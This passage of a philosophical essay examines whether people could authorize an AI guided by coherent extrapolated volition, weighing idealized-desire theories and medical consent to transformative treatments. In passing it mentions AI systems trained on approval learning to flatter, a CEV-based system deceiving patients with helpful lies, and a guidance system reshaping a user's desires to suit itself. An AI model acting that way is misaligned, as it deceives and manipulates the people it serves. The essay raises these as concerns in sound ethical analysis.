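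Enoch thinks that theories that base a person's good on her desires face the same problem. If her desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. If the correction is meant to bring her desires closer to what is really good for her, something other than her desires must make it good. Defenders could answer that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more than plausible results. He objects less to philosophers who openly set out to revise ordinary ideas about value. As Sobel points out, many defenders of idealization describe their work that way.

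Sobel had attacked full-information theories in 1994, but in 2009 he defended idealization against Enoch. He describes a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. They can do this without knowing which flavor anyone hopes will win. The precautions do help her track an independent fact, what each flavor is like for her, but there need not be a further fact about which one she ought to prefer.

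On this view, idealization gives a person what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of her options. Without one, she in a sense desires something else, because she wants the option as she falsely imagines it. Her informed desires needn't seem foreign to her. Travelers who ask local people where to eat don't feel that the desires they form from the answer belong to somebody else.

This is a good reply to Enoch, and it helps CEV considerably, because the machine would supply the forecast that Paul says the person lacks. But Sobel adds that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't guarantee such a forecast. A procedure that gave the taster a craving for salt would give her no more information about vanilla. So for each change CEV involves, we can ask whether it improves a person's forecast of her options or alters the person using it.

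### What each change would do

Several small cases from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith help answer this. In one, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop trying to make Doggo happy, but he could still care about real puppies. Learning the truth would correct his means without changing his end, as it does when Fred asks for the wrong box. Carlsmith suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they mistake it for this kind of correction.

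Facts can also change a person's ends. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject that passion if she learned that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. The discovery would remove one of her ends even if supporting the cause did impress Beatrice, though it would do so by a standard she already accepts about which motives are good.

CEV's wording doesn't separately mention knowing what things are like, but a machine that left it out would lack something Rawls and Railton thought a person needed. Carlsmith's Denny is about to buy a $10,000 grand piano, although he knows the money could be expected to save several lives through a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives vividly enough, he would donate the money. A forecast that includes this imagining looks better, but a fair test would have him imagine the piano just as vividly, as the ice cream tasters have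 to be equally hungry for every flavor.

Some experiences also change what a person values. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce bliss, whose users come to regard time in them as the highest good. Someone who now cares more about other things can learn exactly what the bliss is like only through an experience that would make her agree with those users. This is a transformative experience in Paul's strict sense, and a demand for accurate information alone can lead to it.

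Thinking faster or for longer can reveal that a person's preferences conflict. Francene would rather vacation in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York, and she keeps paying to exchange her tickets. Since she also wants to keep her money, she has a reason to break the circle, but that reason doesn't tell her where to break it. Giovanni has a similar problem with three moral beliefs:

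- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third belief, but someone else might give up the second and start donating. With more thought, both would see that they have to change their minds, but their goals might move in opposite directions. In physics, people can prefer the simpler of two theories because simpler theories have tended to be true. Carlsmith asks why simplicity should matter as much in ethics if there is no independent truth for a moral theory to match.

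The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" explicitly changes what a person wants. Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't. An idealized Harriet would lack this malice, as an idealized Fred would lack his hatred of Steve. Harriet wishes for the change, so it doesn't simply happen to her. But Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should always override them. A man whose upbringing has left him ashamed of loving other men may also wish he were someone else, and a machine that granted his wish would remove the wrong desire.

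Growing up farther together is the hardest change to describe as a correction. Carlsmith imagines meeting a woman called Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency. In this scenario, he moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and spends time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he would have come to care about other things, and he would not have been mistaken about his options in either life. Yudkowsky is right that nobody's values mature in isolation, but a machine's prediction of how people would mature together depends on assumptions about who meets whom.

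A narrower version of CEV could correct only mistakes like Alfred's. People could authorize it based on ends they already have, without assessing an unfamiliar self, so much of the case against authorization would not apply. But it would leave most of the ends of an American of 1800 unchanged, including those that CEV's more doubtful changes were meant to correct.

### How far is too far?

Yudkowsky's notion of distance offers another way to limit the machine. The distance of an extrapolated wish depends on how hard it would be to get the present person to agree to it. Fred's wish for box B is only a short distance away, because he would agree to it as soon as someone told him where the diamond was.

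At short distance, a machine that acts without asking mostly saves time, because it could have told Fred about the diamond and waited for him to change his mind. But at long distance, nothing it could say to him now would get him to agree, so distance is a helpful guide to when a prediction can stand in for permission.

But distance doesn't distinguish means from ends. A cure might depend on chemistry Fred will never understand, but it would still be a means to the health he wants, and he could tell whether it had worked.

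Ends, on the other hand, can change very quickly. In another of Carlsmith's cases, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. A description of its effects would horrify her, but if she read the book, she would agree with it by the last page. The wishes of the egoist she would become are therefore at short distance if giving her the novel counts as explaining them to her, and much further away if it doesn't. A rule that limited the machine to short distances would need a second rule about what counts as an explanation.

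One rule Carlsmith considers is to distrust persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. This rules out a pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything, but not the novel, which might persuade people because of its content. The rule would also count against a woman's love for her home town, since she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there.

### Letting present values judge

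Yudkowsky raises a similar problem in his comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea. A machine with a good model of him would predict this, and he doesn't want that prediction to count as a reason to give him heroin. So he doubts that the right judgment of a life is always the one a person would make after living it.

He suggests that the machine should instead predict the experiences and let his present values judge them. Those values include his views about acquiring new desires and having them satisfied. The machine would avoid what he calls "direct empathy," which means turning the addict's urges into equally strong reasons for satisfying them.

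Suppose, with invented numbers, that the addict would rate a life with a steady supply of heroin at 100. The sober man, given an accurate description, rates the same life at −50 and his present life at 20. A machine that adopted the addict's rating would compare 100 with 20 and choose heroin, while one that used the sober man's ratings would compare −50 with 20 and leave him as he is. The second machine would still count the addict's 100, but only as a fact about the strength of his craving, which the sober man may consider one of the worst things about the addict's life.

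Because only one self gives scores, the machine doesn't have to put two selves on a common scale. The method also handles the egoist novel, because the altruist would judge the egoist's life by altruistic values and presumably dislike it. It is harder to say whether the method leaves room for moral growth.

A machine that only predicts the changed self still leaves some room for a person's values to change. Fred's present values condemn hatred, so they favor a less hateful Fred. A person can also want to acquire new tastes, as when someone takes a classical music course hoping to love what now bores her. A slaveholder in 1800 who cares about suffering wherever it occurs might come to condemn slavery after seeing an accurate forecast of what enslaved people go through. But the forecast won't help if he is convinced that their suffering matters less than his own comfort. Only a changed self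 would hold the values that condemn him, and the same instruction that keeps Yudkowsky from heroin prevents the machine from adopting that self's desires, so the slaveholder would not become an abolitionist.

Paul's problem also returns in a different form. The method assumes that the predicted experience can be evaluated by a person's present values. That is reasonable for ice cream, because tasting a new flavor rarely changes what people want from it. But a mother's love for her child is a large part of what having the child is like, and it also changes her values. The machine would have to include the love in the experience while keeping it from influencing the judgment, and it might then be judging something quite unlike parenthood. If a childless woman's values don't yet settle how much such a love is worth, there is no answer for the machine to find, however well it predicts the experience.

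Yudkowsky offers this as a direction to explore. He says it mainly moves Sobel's objection into the problem of working out a person's wishes, rather than answering it. There, he says, the machine would have to show care for future selves without taking over their desires.

### A self with a brain the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith's best-known case takes full information literally. He thinks a being who had it would be more like a god than a well-read human, and he imagines "galaxy Joe," a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines, computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe gravely warns him that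 choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

Even if a machine predicted all of this perfectly and Joe knew what he would want after the change, he would still have to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become alien to him. Carlsmith criticizes the view that things are valuable to a person *because* her idealized self would want them. On that view, no independent fact about the light patterns could settle the matter. Joe could appeal only to the authority of galaxy Joe's wishes, and he is unsure about that authority.

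A robot built to make paperclips might not have this difficulty. If its goal were written in one part of its program, engineers could make it far more intelligent and check that the goal was still the same. Human wants are tangled, and different ways of sorting them out would produce different idealized selves. So something has to determine which way is right for Joe.

Carlsmith doesn't think the facts alone can settle what Joe's idealized self would want. Joe could have full information and still have conflicting desires, and the order in which he learned things might affect what he ended up valuing. He could appeal to his present views about how to reflect, much as CEV uses people's own wishes to guide the extrapolation. But these views may conflict too, and if they settled how he should reflect, he could never be wrong about it. He might prefer a way of reflecting that locked in a false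 belief at the start. Asking his idealized self how to idealize him is circular, and a self brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could also approve of the process that produced it.

Agreement among the selves Joe could plausibly become might rescue part of the view. Perhaps nearly all of them would refuse to spend their resources on eating bricks, which would give him a good reason not to do it. Such agreement would help him avoid disasters, but it would be less useful for choosing between puppies and light patterns, because a self who had never acquired galaxy Joe's concepts could have no opinion about the light patterns.

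Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves are candidate advisors, with authority over her only if she grants it. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, along with whatever parts of him had produced it. Carlsmith is more inclined to listen to a modest idealization, a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere and has unlimited patience but isn't much cleverer than he is.

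If granting authority is up to the person, it is hard to say what would count as granting it wrongly. Carlsmith accepts that some of these choices can't be mistaken. He hopes they needn't be arbitrary, but says he hasn't worked this out. Someone who believes that things can be good regardless of what anyone wants would object that there is a right answer about the light patterns, and that galaxy Joe may know it. But Joe would still need some reason to believe that a being he can't understand knows the answer. Even if galaxy Joe were right, that alone wouldn't entitle him to take over Joe's decisions.

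### Two alternatives from 2026

Some recent work on alignment tries to improve on people's present wishes without predicting where those wishes would end up. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, agree with Yudkowsky that AI should aim at something better than what people now reward. They point out that systems trained on human approval learn to flatter. But they reject coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as "volitional all the way down" because its standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. They also object that applying CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation first.

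Kazeev and Phan instead propose a fixed minimum. An AI should solve people's problems competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and it should adapt to people's different values within these limits. They argue that achieving almost any set of goals requires these qualities, which gives the minimum "an objectivity of means, not of ends." This avoids much of Enoch's challenge because it focuses on qualities that can be tested against something other than approval. Researchers can compare a system's forecasts with what happens, and its stated confidence with the probabilities it computes internally.

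The difference from CEV is clearest for helpful lies. Patients who are overconfident about a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it. If a system built on CEV concluded that idealized humanity would approve of deceiving them, it would do so. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this whatever idealized humanity wanted. Many people would find that reassuring, but honesty is hard to defend as a means in this example, since the lie works better. Kazeev and Phan also describe their minimum as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, so they too appeal to what people want after reflection, though much less ambitiously than Yudkowsky does. And the minimum wouldn't help Joe, because he could build either of his two worlds honestly and competently.

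In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They treat coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a forerunner of their program, but they don't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Ideas of a good life vary between cultures, and people's needs and values change as they age. They want many people and communities to set their own goals for AI and keep revising them.

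Laukkonen and colleagues also allow for what they call consented guidance, in which a user authorizes a system to help align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals. They contrast this with technocratic imposition, where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Harriet could ask for help with her malice on these terms, and the system wouldn't need to predict or obey a perfected Harriet.

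This puts the decision with the present person, as Carlsmith does, but it depends on her higher-order goals being clear and her own. The man who is ashamed of loving other men might also ask for help to change that. A system could also influence the goals it was supposed to serve. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a shift in a user's desires from impulsive to reflective may be an early sign that a system is helping her. But a system that talks to her every day might have caused the shift, and her new desires might suit the system better than they suit her. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open what the system should do when its estimate of her long-term flourishing conflicts with what she says she wants. If she authorized its guidance in January and objects to it in June, the system would need a way to determine whether the January agreement still counts.

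## What would valid consent to an unforeseeable change of self require?

If a woman agrees to a system's guidance in January, her agreement can bind her in June only if it was valid when she gave it. Medicine has the most detailed rules about validity, because surgeons do things to people that would be assault without their permission. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, lists five conditions that lawyers, doctors and philosophers commonly set. The patient must be competent to decide, the doctor must tell her the relevant facts, and she must understand them, choose voluntarily, and give her consent.

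Someone considering an idealizing change could meet most of these conditions. She may be sane and under no pressure, and the designers may tell her everything they know. Understanding is the hardest condition to meet, because the designers can't tell her what it is like to be the changed self and may not know what that self will care about.

### How much does she have to understand?

Patients don't have to understand everything about a treatment to consent to it. If they did, only doctors could consent. The usual test is whether a fact is material, which roughly means that it bears on something the patient cares about. In Jacobs's examples, the gauge of a needle isn't material, but a risk of infertility is.

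People can validly consent to losing a leg without knowing what living with one leg will be like. A patient who loves hiking can still relate the loss to something she knows, such as a summer when a broken ankle kept her at home. An idealizing change is harder to assess in this way because it might also end her love of hiking.

Outside medicine, people can bind themselves while knowing much less. Jacobs mentions a customer who orders champagne in a club without asking the price, and a drunk gambler who stakes his savings on one spin of a roulette wheel. He also imagines someone who pays $20 to roll a die without knowing how many sides it has or what surprise she will get if she rolls a 1. The bet is probably foolish, but the decision is still hers.

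Jacobs uses these cases to separate two purposes of informed consent. One is permission, which keeps doctors from treating people against their will. The other is to help a patient choose the treatment that fits her values. He thinks a patient can give permission for a transformative treatment, but that nobody can help her match it to her values if it may replace them. The case against authorizing an idealized self assumes that a person can authorize only what she can assess by her own standards. That is plausible for choosing a treatment that fits her values, but authorization seems closer to permission.

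Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, goes further and denies that ignorance or false belief makes a person's decision any less autonomous. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, reports a series of studies which found that ordinary people accept consent as valid if the person is capable of making decisions, even if she doesn't make this one rationally or authentically.

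Still, the law protects patients more than gamblers. A man who bets on black because the last four spins were red has made a mistake about probability, but he still loses his money. A patient who joins a clinical trial because she thinks its purpose is to treat her, when its purpose is to collect data, may not have validly consented. Jacobs attributes the difference to the doctor's duty of care and greater knowledge. By that reasoning, consent to an idealizing AI should meet at least the medical standard, because the AI's makers would know far more about it than the people agreeing to it, and the AI might know more than its makers.

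The trial participant has the wrong idea of what she is agreeing to. A person who realizes she can't foresee the result is in a better position, because she knows what kind of gamble she is taking. But if designers tell her the machine will make her wiser, and she pictures herself as she is now but calmer, she may be making the participant's mistake.

### Psychedelic therapy

In psychedelic therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin or LSD with a therapist's support. Many patients have what researchers call mystical experiences. They feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has dissolved, and they say they can't put the experience into words. Some also leave treatment with different priorities. Jacobs thinks consent is difficult because of this change in priorities, not because the experience is new, which is true of any unfamiliar drug that acts on the mind.

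Doctors can warn patients about much of this. In one proposed consent process, doctors tell patients that they may feel they have lost themselves and may become more spiritual even if they aren't now. Another has patients talk to former patients. But no one can tell a particular patient which of these things will happen to her. Several therapists interviewed for *Synergies in psychedelic-assisted therapy* said that the exact nature of a patient's experience was unpredictable.

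Jacobs cites an early analysis of several psilocybin studies in which 18 percent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said for the worse. For relationships, the figures were 25 and 7 percent. So at least three-quarters reported neither kind of change in their values. Changes seem much more common in *A Transformative Trip?*, for which Beit, Blevins and Evans interviewed 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. Twenty described insights that they apparently couldn't have reached without the drug, and 25 reported some change in identity, values, desires or behavior, most often in behavior. But people who go on a retreat are often looking for change, and interviews can't show how many would have changed anyway.

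A trial for smokers shows more clearly how a patient's reasons for consenting can become less important to them after treatment. The participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times before. Many of those who succeeded this time said afterwards that quitting was one of the least important effects of the study. Nothing suggests that they regretted taking part, but they had weighed the risks of an experimental drug against a goal that turned out to matter much less to them once they had reached it.

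Jacobs concludes that patients can authorize psychedelic therapy but can't give *informed* consent to it in the usual medical sense. He compares the decision to marriage, which people enter validly without knowing how it will change them. He would still treat willing patients if doctors tell them how strange the treatment is and that the illness they came in with may come to seem unimportant. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* argues that patients often know enough to give informed consent. The two sides disagree partly about terminology, since both would let a well-prepared patient go ahead.

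Even larger trials may not give a patient the information she needs, because of a problem that Paul and Healy (2018) raise in *Transformative Treatments*. Researchers estimate a treatment's effect by comparing treated people with similar untreated people, but a transformative treatment may turn the treated group into people of a different kind. Suppose doctors randomly assign depressed patients to a drug or a placebo, and later ask how well their lives are going by the standards that matter most to them. The treated patients answer 8 on average and the others 6. The drug may have improved their lives, or it may have given them standards that their lives already met. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

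### Brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send a weak current to chosen areas of the brain. Doctors use it mainly to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and experimentally for depression. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) gives hypersexuality and apathy as examples of the changes that worry ethicists. Doctors can tell patients that some people have changed in these ways after the treatment, but they can't say with much confidence how often the stimulation itself changes someone's personality. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021), a review, lists the lack of randomized trials among the general weaknesses of the evidence.

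Some of the findings are reassuring. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* found that deep brain stimulation didn't significantly alter Parkinson's patients' values, judging by the activities they preferred. This measure is indirect, since someone could keep gardening for new reasons. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* describes interviews with six patients and five caregivers before the operation and nine months after stimulation began. The patients who benefited felt reconnected with the people they had been before their illness, though still far from their ideal selves. They had therefore consented to something they partly knew, whereas someone authorizing an idealized version of themselves has no memory of being that person.

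Telling patients the facts doesn't always give them realistic expectations. The *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* report that Parkinson's patients discussed their expectations with several members of the medical team. Even so, the symptoms they most often hoped to improve included some that stimulation usually doesn't help. If patients can misunderstand a forecast about familiar symptoms, designers should not assume that people who have read a forecast about their future values have understood it.

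In a much-discussed Dutch case, doctors asked a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease to choose whether to live with his stimulator on or off. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* reports that the stimulator had made him permanently manic and that medication couldn't control the mania. With the device on, he could move fairly well but wasn't competent to make decisions, and he would have to live in a psychiatric ward. With it off, his mind was clear, but he was so disabled that he would need a nursing home. *No going back?* argues that being able to switch the device off made valid consent easier to obtain, because the patient could decide while he was competent. By then he had also experienced both states. One philosopher suggested that he might have chosen to keep the device on because he felt more authentic that way, but this is speculation, not based on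 anything he is known to have said.

The doctors had a good reason to ask the man with the clear mind, since only he was competent. That reason doesn't apply to an idealizing change, where both selves would be competent and the later one probably more so.

### Foreseeing one's own changes

Patients could make up for some of the missing information if they were good at predicting how they themselves would change, but *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people predict this poorly. The study measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Participants reported how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they expected to change in the next, or both. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. They were also willing to overpay for future chances to enjoy things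 they currently liked.

This comparison relies on memory. Jarrett (2013) objected soon afterwards, in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, that the result would be easier to believe with data on how much people had actually changed. If the older group exaggerated how different they used to be, the younger group's predictions might have been about right.

*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Harris and Busseri, 2020) defends a study that questioned the same American adults three times, about nine years apart. In the second round, people rated their present life satisfaction, recalled it from ten years earlier and predicted it for ten years later. Harris and Busseri could check the memories against the first round and the predictions against the third. Most people were accurate or expected too much change.

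Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that this analysis had focused on average trends instead of individual differences. Averages can mislead, because if half of a group becomes two points happier and the other half two points less happy, a prediction of no change matches the average even though it is wrong for every member. But Harris and Busseri maintain that their result holds for most individuals.

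Their study is the better test of foresight, but it covers only life satisfaction. A person can correctly predict that she will be as happy at fifty as she is at forty without foreseeing that she will become religious. The 2013 study did cover values, but it has no record of how people actually changed. Even if its result is right, a person could partly correct for the illusion by expecting to change more than seems likely to her, though she still wouldn't know in which direction.

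### An earlier self's instructions

Someone who fears dementia can sign an advance directive, with instructions for doctors to follow when she can no longer decide. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and leafed through mysteries she couldn't follow. A medical student who visited her called her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposed that, while still well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. The hard question is whether her doctors should let her die if she caught pneumonia.

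Dworkin distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from what he called her critical interests, which concern the kind of life she thinks it is good to have led. Margo could still enjoy experiences, but she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin thought her earlier view should stand.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't have the kind of overall plan Dworkin had in mind. She also pointed out that people who sign such directives usually know little about what dementia will be like for them. Competent people are free to change their minds when life turns out better than they feared, and Dresser thought holding Margo to her old instructions would deny her that freedom.

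Dworkin sided with the earlier Margo because the later one could no longer judge. An idealized self can judge, so his argument doesn't give a present person the power to bind it. For example, she couldn't sign an instruction forbidding her wiser self to ever leave her church. His argument doesn't help AI designers much either. A woman who accepted a system's guidance in January and objects in June is competent on both dates, and a doctor whose patient objected like this would have to stop. The system might predict that she will be grateful if it continues, but a doctor couldn't override a competent refusal on that basis.

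Dresser's point about ignorance is another reason to let her withdraw. By June she has lived with the guidance for five months and knows more about it than when she signed. But the guidance may also have changed her. Jacobs quotes two writers who compare psychoanalysis to a religious conversion. People imagine they can go back to how they were if they dislike the result, but after the conversion they no longer want to. If the guidance has changed her in the same way, a right to withdraw will be of little use to her.

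### An outcome, a risk or a procedure

People consent to things under a description, so agreeing to a treatment described one way doesn't mean agreeing to it described another way. A woman who agrees to become wiser has not authorized becoming someone who is bored by her children, even if the same process would do both.

A person might consent to an outcome, as a patient does when asking for a new hip. She can do this for small idealizing changes she already wants, such as losing a particular resentment, but not for an idealized self whose values nobody can describe yet.

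She might consent to a risk. The hip patient also accepts a small chance of infection, which she doesn't want but can compare with the pain she has now. Someone considering an idealizing change could accept a chance of ending up with values she now finds hateful, although neither she nor the designers could put a number on it. That would be like rolling Jacobs's die. If she understands this, her permission could be valid, and she would have little to complain about if the change went badly. But accepting a risk doesn't mean agreeing to obey whatever comes of it.

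For that, she would have to consent to a procedure. Patients in a randomized trial do this when they agree to let chance decide which treatment they get. Two people in a dispute do it when they accept an arbitrator, whose ruling binds them although neither knows what it will be. Consent to a procedure fits CEV better than the other two kinds, since a person can understand how a procedure works without imagining the selves it will consult. It may be the only one of the three that could cover the verdicts of a self she can't foresee.

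Arbitration works partly because it is limited. A tenant who lets an arbitrator decide who gets the deposit knows the largest sum she can lose, and the arbitrator has no authority over the rest of her life. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would cover everything a powerful AI could affect, and one clause of Yudkowsky's formula allows the process to rewrite its own rules. If it did, a woman who had consented to the original procedure would be subject to a new one that she had agreed to only in the sense that the old procedure produced it. She could more easily consent to a version that dealt with a stated range of questions and couldn't change its own rules without asking her.

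### The consent she would have given

If nobody can get a person's actual consent, perhaps it is enough that she would have consented. Doctors reason this way about an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, finds this puzzling. Hypothetical water doesn't relieve thirst, so it isn't obvious why consent that a patient would have given, but didn't, should justify treating her.

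Enoch resists the objection that the patient would agree because she wants to live, and that this wish is enough to justify the transfusion, so her imagined consent adds nothing. She might have agreed out of fear, for her family's sake, or to finish a philosophy paper, and it may be permissible to go ahead in all these cases. The doctor only needs to know that she would have agreed. But Enoch admits that this defense is weaker when the question is what someone would accept if she were *rational*, because that may already be a question about what good reasons there are. Asking what she would accept if she were wiser raises the same problem. If a wiser woman would consent because the change is good, the designers are relying on the claim that it is good, and they should have to defend that claim directly.

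Enoch's account begins with two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic. Her refusal comes from a commitment she identifies with, whereas he may regard his fear as something to overcome. On this account, hypothetical consent matters when it reflects a person's deep commitments, because treating her against them would alienate her from her own life.

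Autonomy has another side, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He imagines asking his daughter for the salt at dinner and her refusing because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but what he puts on his food is for him to decide. If he insists, it makes no difference that he would have decided otherwise under better conditions. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect a person from alienation, but it can't replace a decision that person is entitled to make.

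An idealized self's consent has trouble even with the first of these. The question about the unconscious patient changes one thing, her being unconscious, and leaves her commitments as they were. A question about an idealized self may change the commitments too, and then the answer no longer shows what the actual woman is committed to. Using that answer to authorize the idealized self would also be circular:

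1. The idealized self may decide for the woman because she has consented.
2. She hasn't actually consented, but her idealized self would.
3. The idealized self's consent counts as hers because it may decide for her.

To avoid the circle, someone could ask what the woman would say after a full briefing and a quiet week to think. That version of her is close enough to speak for her on many subjects. But she still would not know what it is like to be the idealized self, so she would face the same choice with more information.

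Enoch also suggests a question to put to any ideal advisor. In discussing sex, where he thinks no hypothetical consent can override an actual refusal, he says we should ask whether the advisor would want it to happen *given that the actual person has not agreed*. The answer is very plausibly no, because people care deeply about having the final say over their bodies. Many care almost as much about having the final say over who they become, so their idealized selves, if modeled accurately, might well want the machine to ask them first.

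### A right to find out

Suppose a woman agrees to an idealizing change and her brother wants to stop her. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when such interference is permissible. He thinks the answer can't depend on how good the change will be for her, because her brother often can't know this beforehand any more than she can, and often can't say whether her present or her future interests should count.

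Akhlaghi therefore proposes that people have a moral right, based on the value of self-making, to decide for themselves to discover who they will become. Although a person can't control who she will be after a transformative choice, controlling whether she finds out makes her partly the author of herself. Others then have a duty not to interfere, which becomes stronger the more the choice is likely to affect her core values. Interfering with her decision to go to university needs a much better reason than stopping her from trying a cheeseburger. Even rational argument can violate the right if someone argues too forcefully, or as though he knew what the experience would be like for her.

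The right doesn't protect someone who wants to discover how going on a killing spree would change him, because the wrong to his victims outweighs his right. Some philosophers don't accept that this right exists. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of the account and argues that it handles people's ignorance of the future no better than the views it was meant to replace.

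If Akhlaghi is right, though, a person can be entitled to become an idealized self without foreseeing it. This counts against the premise that authorization requires assessment, at least for changes to oneself. But this entitlement covers only the choices a person makes for herself. Akhlaghi leaves open what happens when people make transformative choices for others.

### People who did not agree

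People also seem to have a corresponding right to stay as they are. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that if people may choose transformation as part of making themselves, they may also refuse it to affirm what they have already made. He uses the example of *The Terminator*, in which a man from the future tells Sarah Connor that her unborn son will save humanity. Silver thinks the man would have wronged her if he had demanded that she become pregnant, even if having the child was the right thing for her to do.

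In ordinary medicine, these two rights rarely conflict. One patient can take psilocybin and another can decline, and each lives with her own decision. But an AI guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes would act on a world that everyone shares. If 95 percent of eight billion people agreed to it, 400 million would still live under a system they had not accepted. They could keep their own values, but the system could still reorganize their towns, schools and jobs to suit someone else's idealized self.

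Requiring everyone to agree would not be neutral, because one person could keep all the others from a change they wanted. Leaving things alone also has effects that nobody consented to. Jacobs similarly argues that withholding a medical treatment can transform a patient's life as much as giving it. People who refused the change would have a serious complaint against a system that made it anyway, but those who wanted it might also have one against a veto.

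Children can't give valid consent to a change of this size, and parents regularly make transformative decisions for them, such as moving abroad, choosing a school or bringing them up in a faith. But parental authority has limits. In one of Silver's examples, Samuel is seventeen and has enough credits to start university a year early. His parents may make him go to school, but Silver thinks they would wrong him by forcing him to start university early, even if he would end up happier. Parents also decide only for their own children, whom they know, and their authority ends when the children grow up, whereas a child born under a permanent AI system would never reach an age at which she could leave it.

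People who don't exist yet can neither agree to a decision nor refuse it. Constitutions and climate policy also affect such people, and governments usually justify those decisions by appealing to future people's interests. That is harder here because the system would help to shape what those people want. They might well approve of the system, but their approval, like a convert's, would be weak evidence because the thing they approve of helped to produce it.

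When patients can't consent, doctors have other ways to justify treatment. In an emergency they do what a reasonable patient would want, and for incapacitated patients they turn to a proxy. Most of the adults whom CEV would govern can answer for themselves, so its designers could not rely on such substitutes for humanity as a whole. Enoch considers a dictatorship whose policies fit the deep commitments of everyone it rules. He grants that this fit would count in its favor, but says it would still be a dictatorship because the people have no say in it.

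## Can a change too large to authorize at once be authorized in steps?

People seldom acquire their deepest values through a single decision like accepting or refusing a medical treatment. A woman who can't tell at twenty what it would be like to care about opera, prayer or her own children may care about them a great deal at forty, after hundreds of small choices. If those choices were reasonable, perhaps she could also reach an idealized self by agreeing to one manageable change at a time.

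### Learning to love music

Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for the gradual work of coming to hold a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp. Her standard example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student can't be taking it for the value of the music, because she doesn't yet hear much value in it and has to work to stay awake. A classmate just wants a good grade. If both got good grades without learning what is good about music, he would have everything he came for, but she would have failed to get what she wanted.

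In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that familiar kinds of reasons can't explain what the aspiring student is doing. She is acting on a proleptic reason, meaning she knows her idea of the good she is pursuing is defective and wants to improve it. Callard describes such a reason as having two faces (quoted in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang's 2025 paper on AI advisors). The near face, which might be her pleasure in a single tune, makes sense to the student now. Only the person she is trying to become can fully see the far face. Someone who chooses for the sake of revelation is curious about whoever she might turn into, whereas the student wants to become a particular sort of person, although she can describe that person only roughly.

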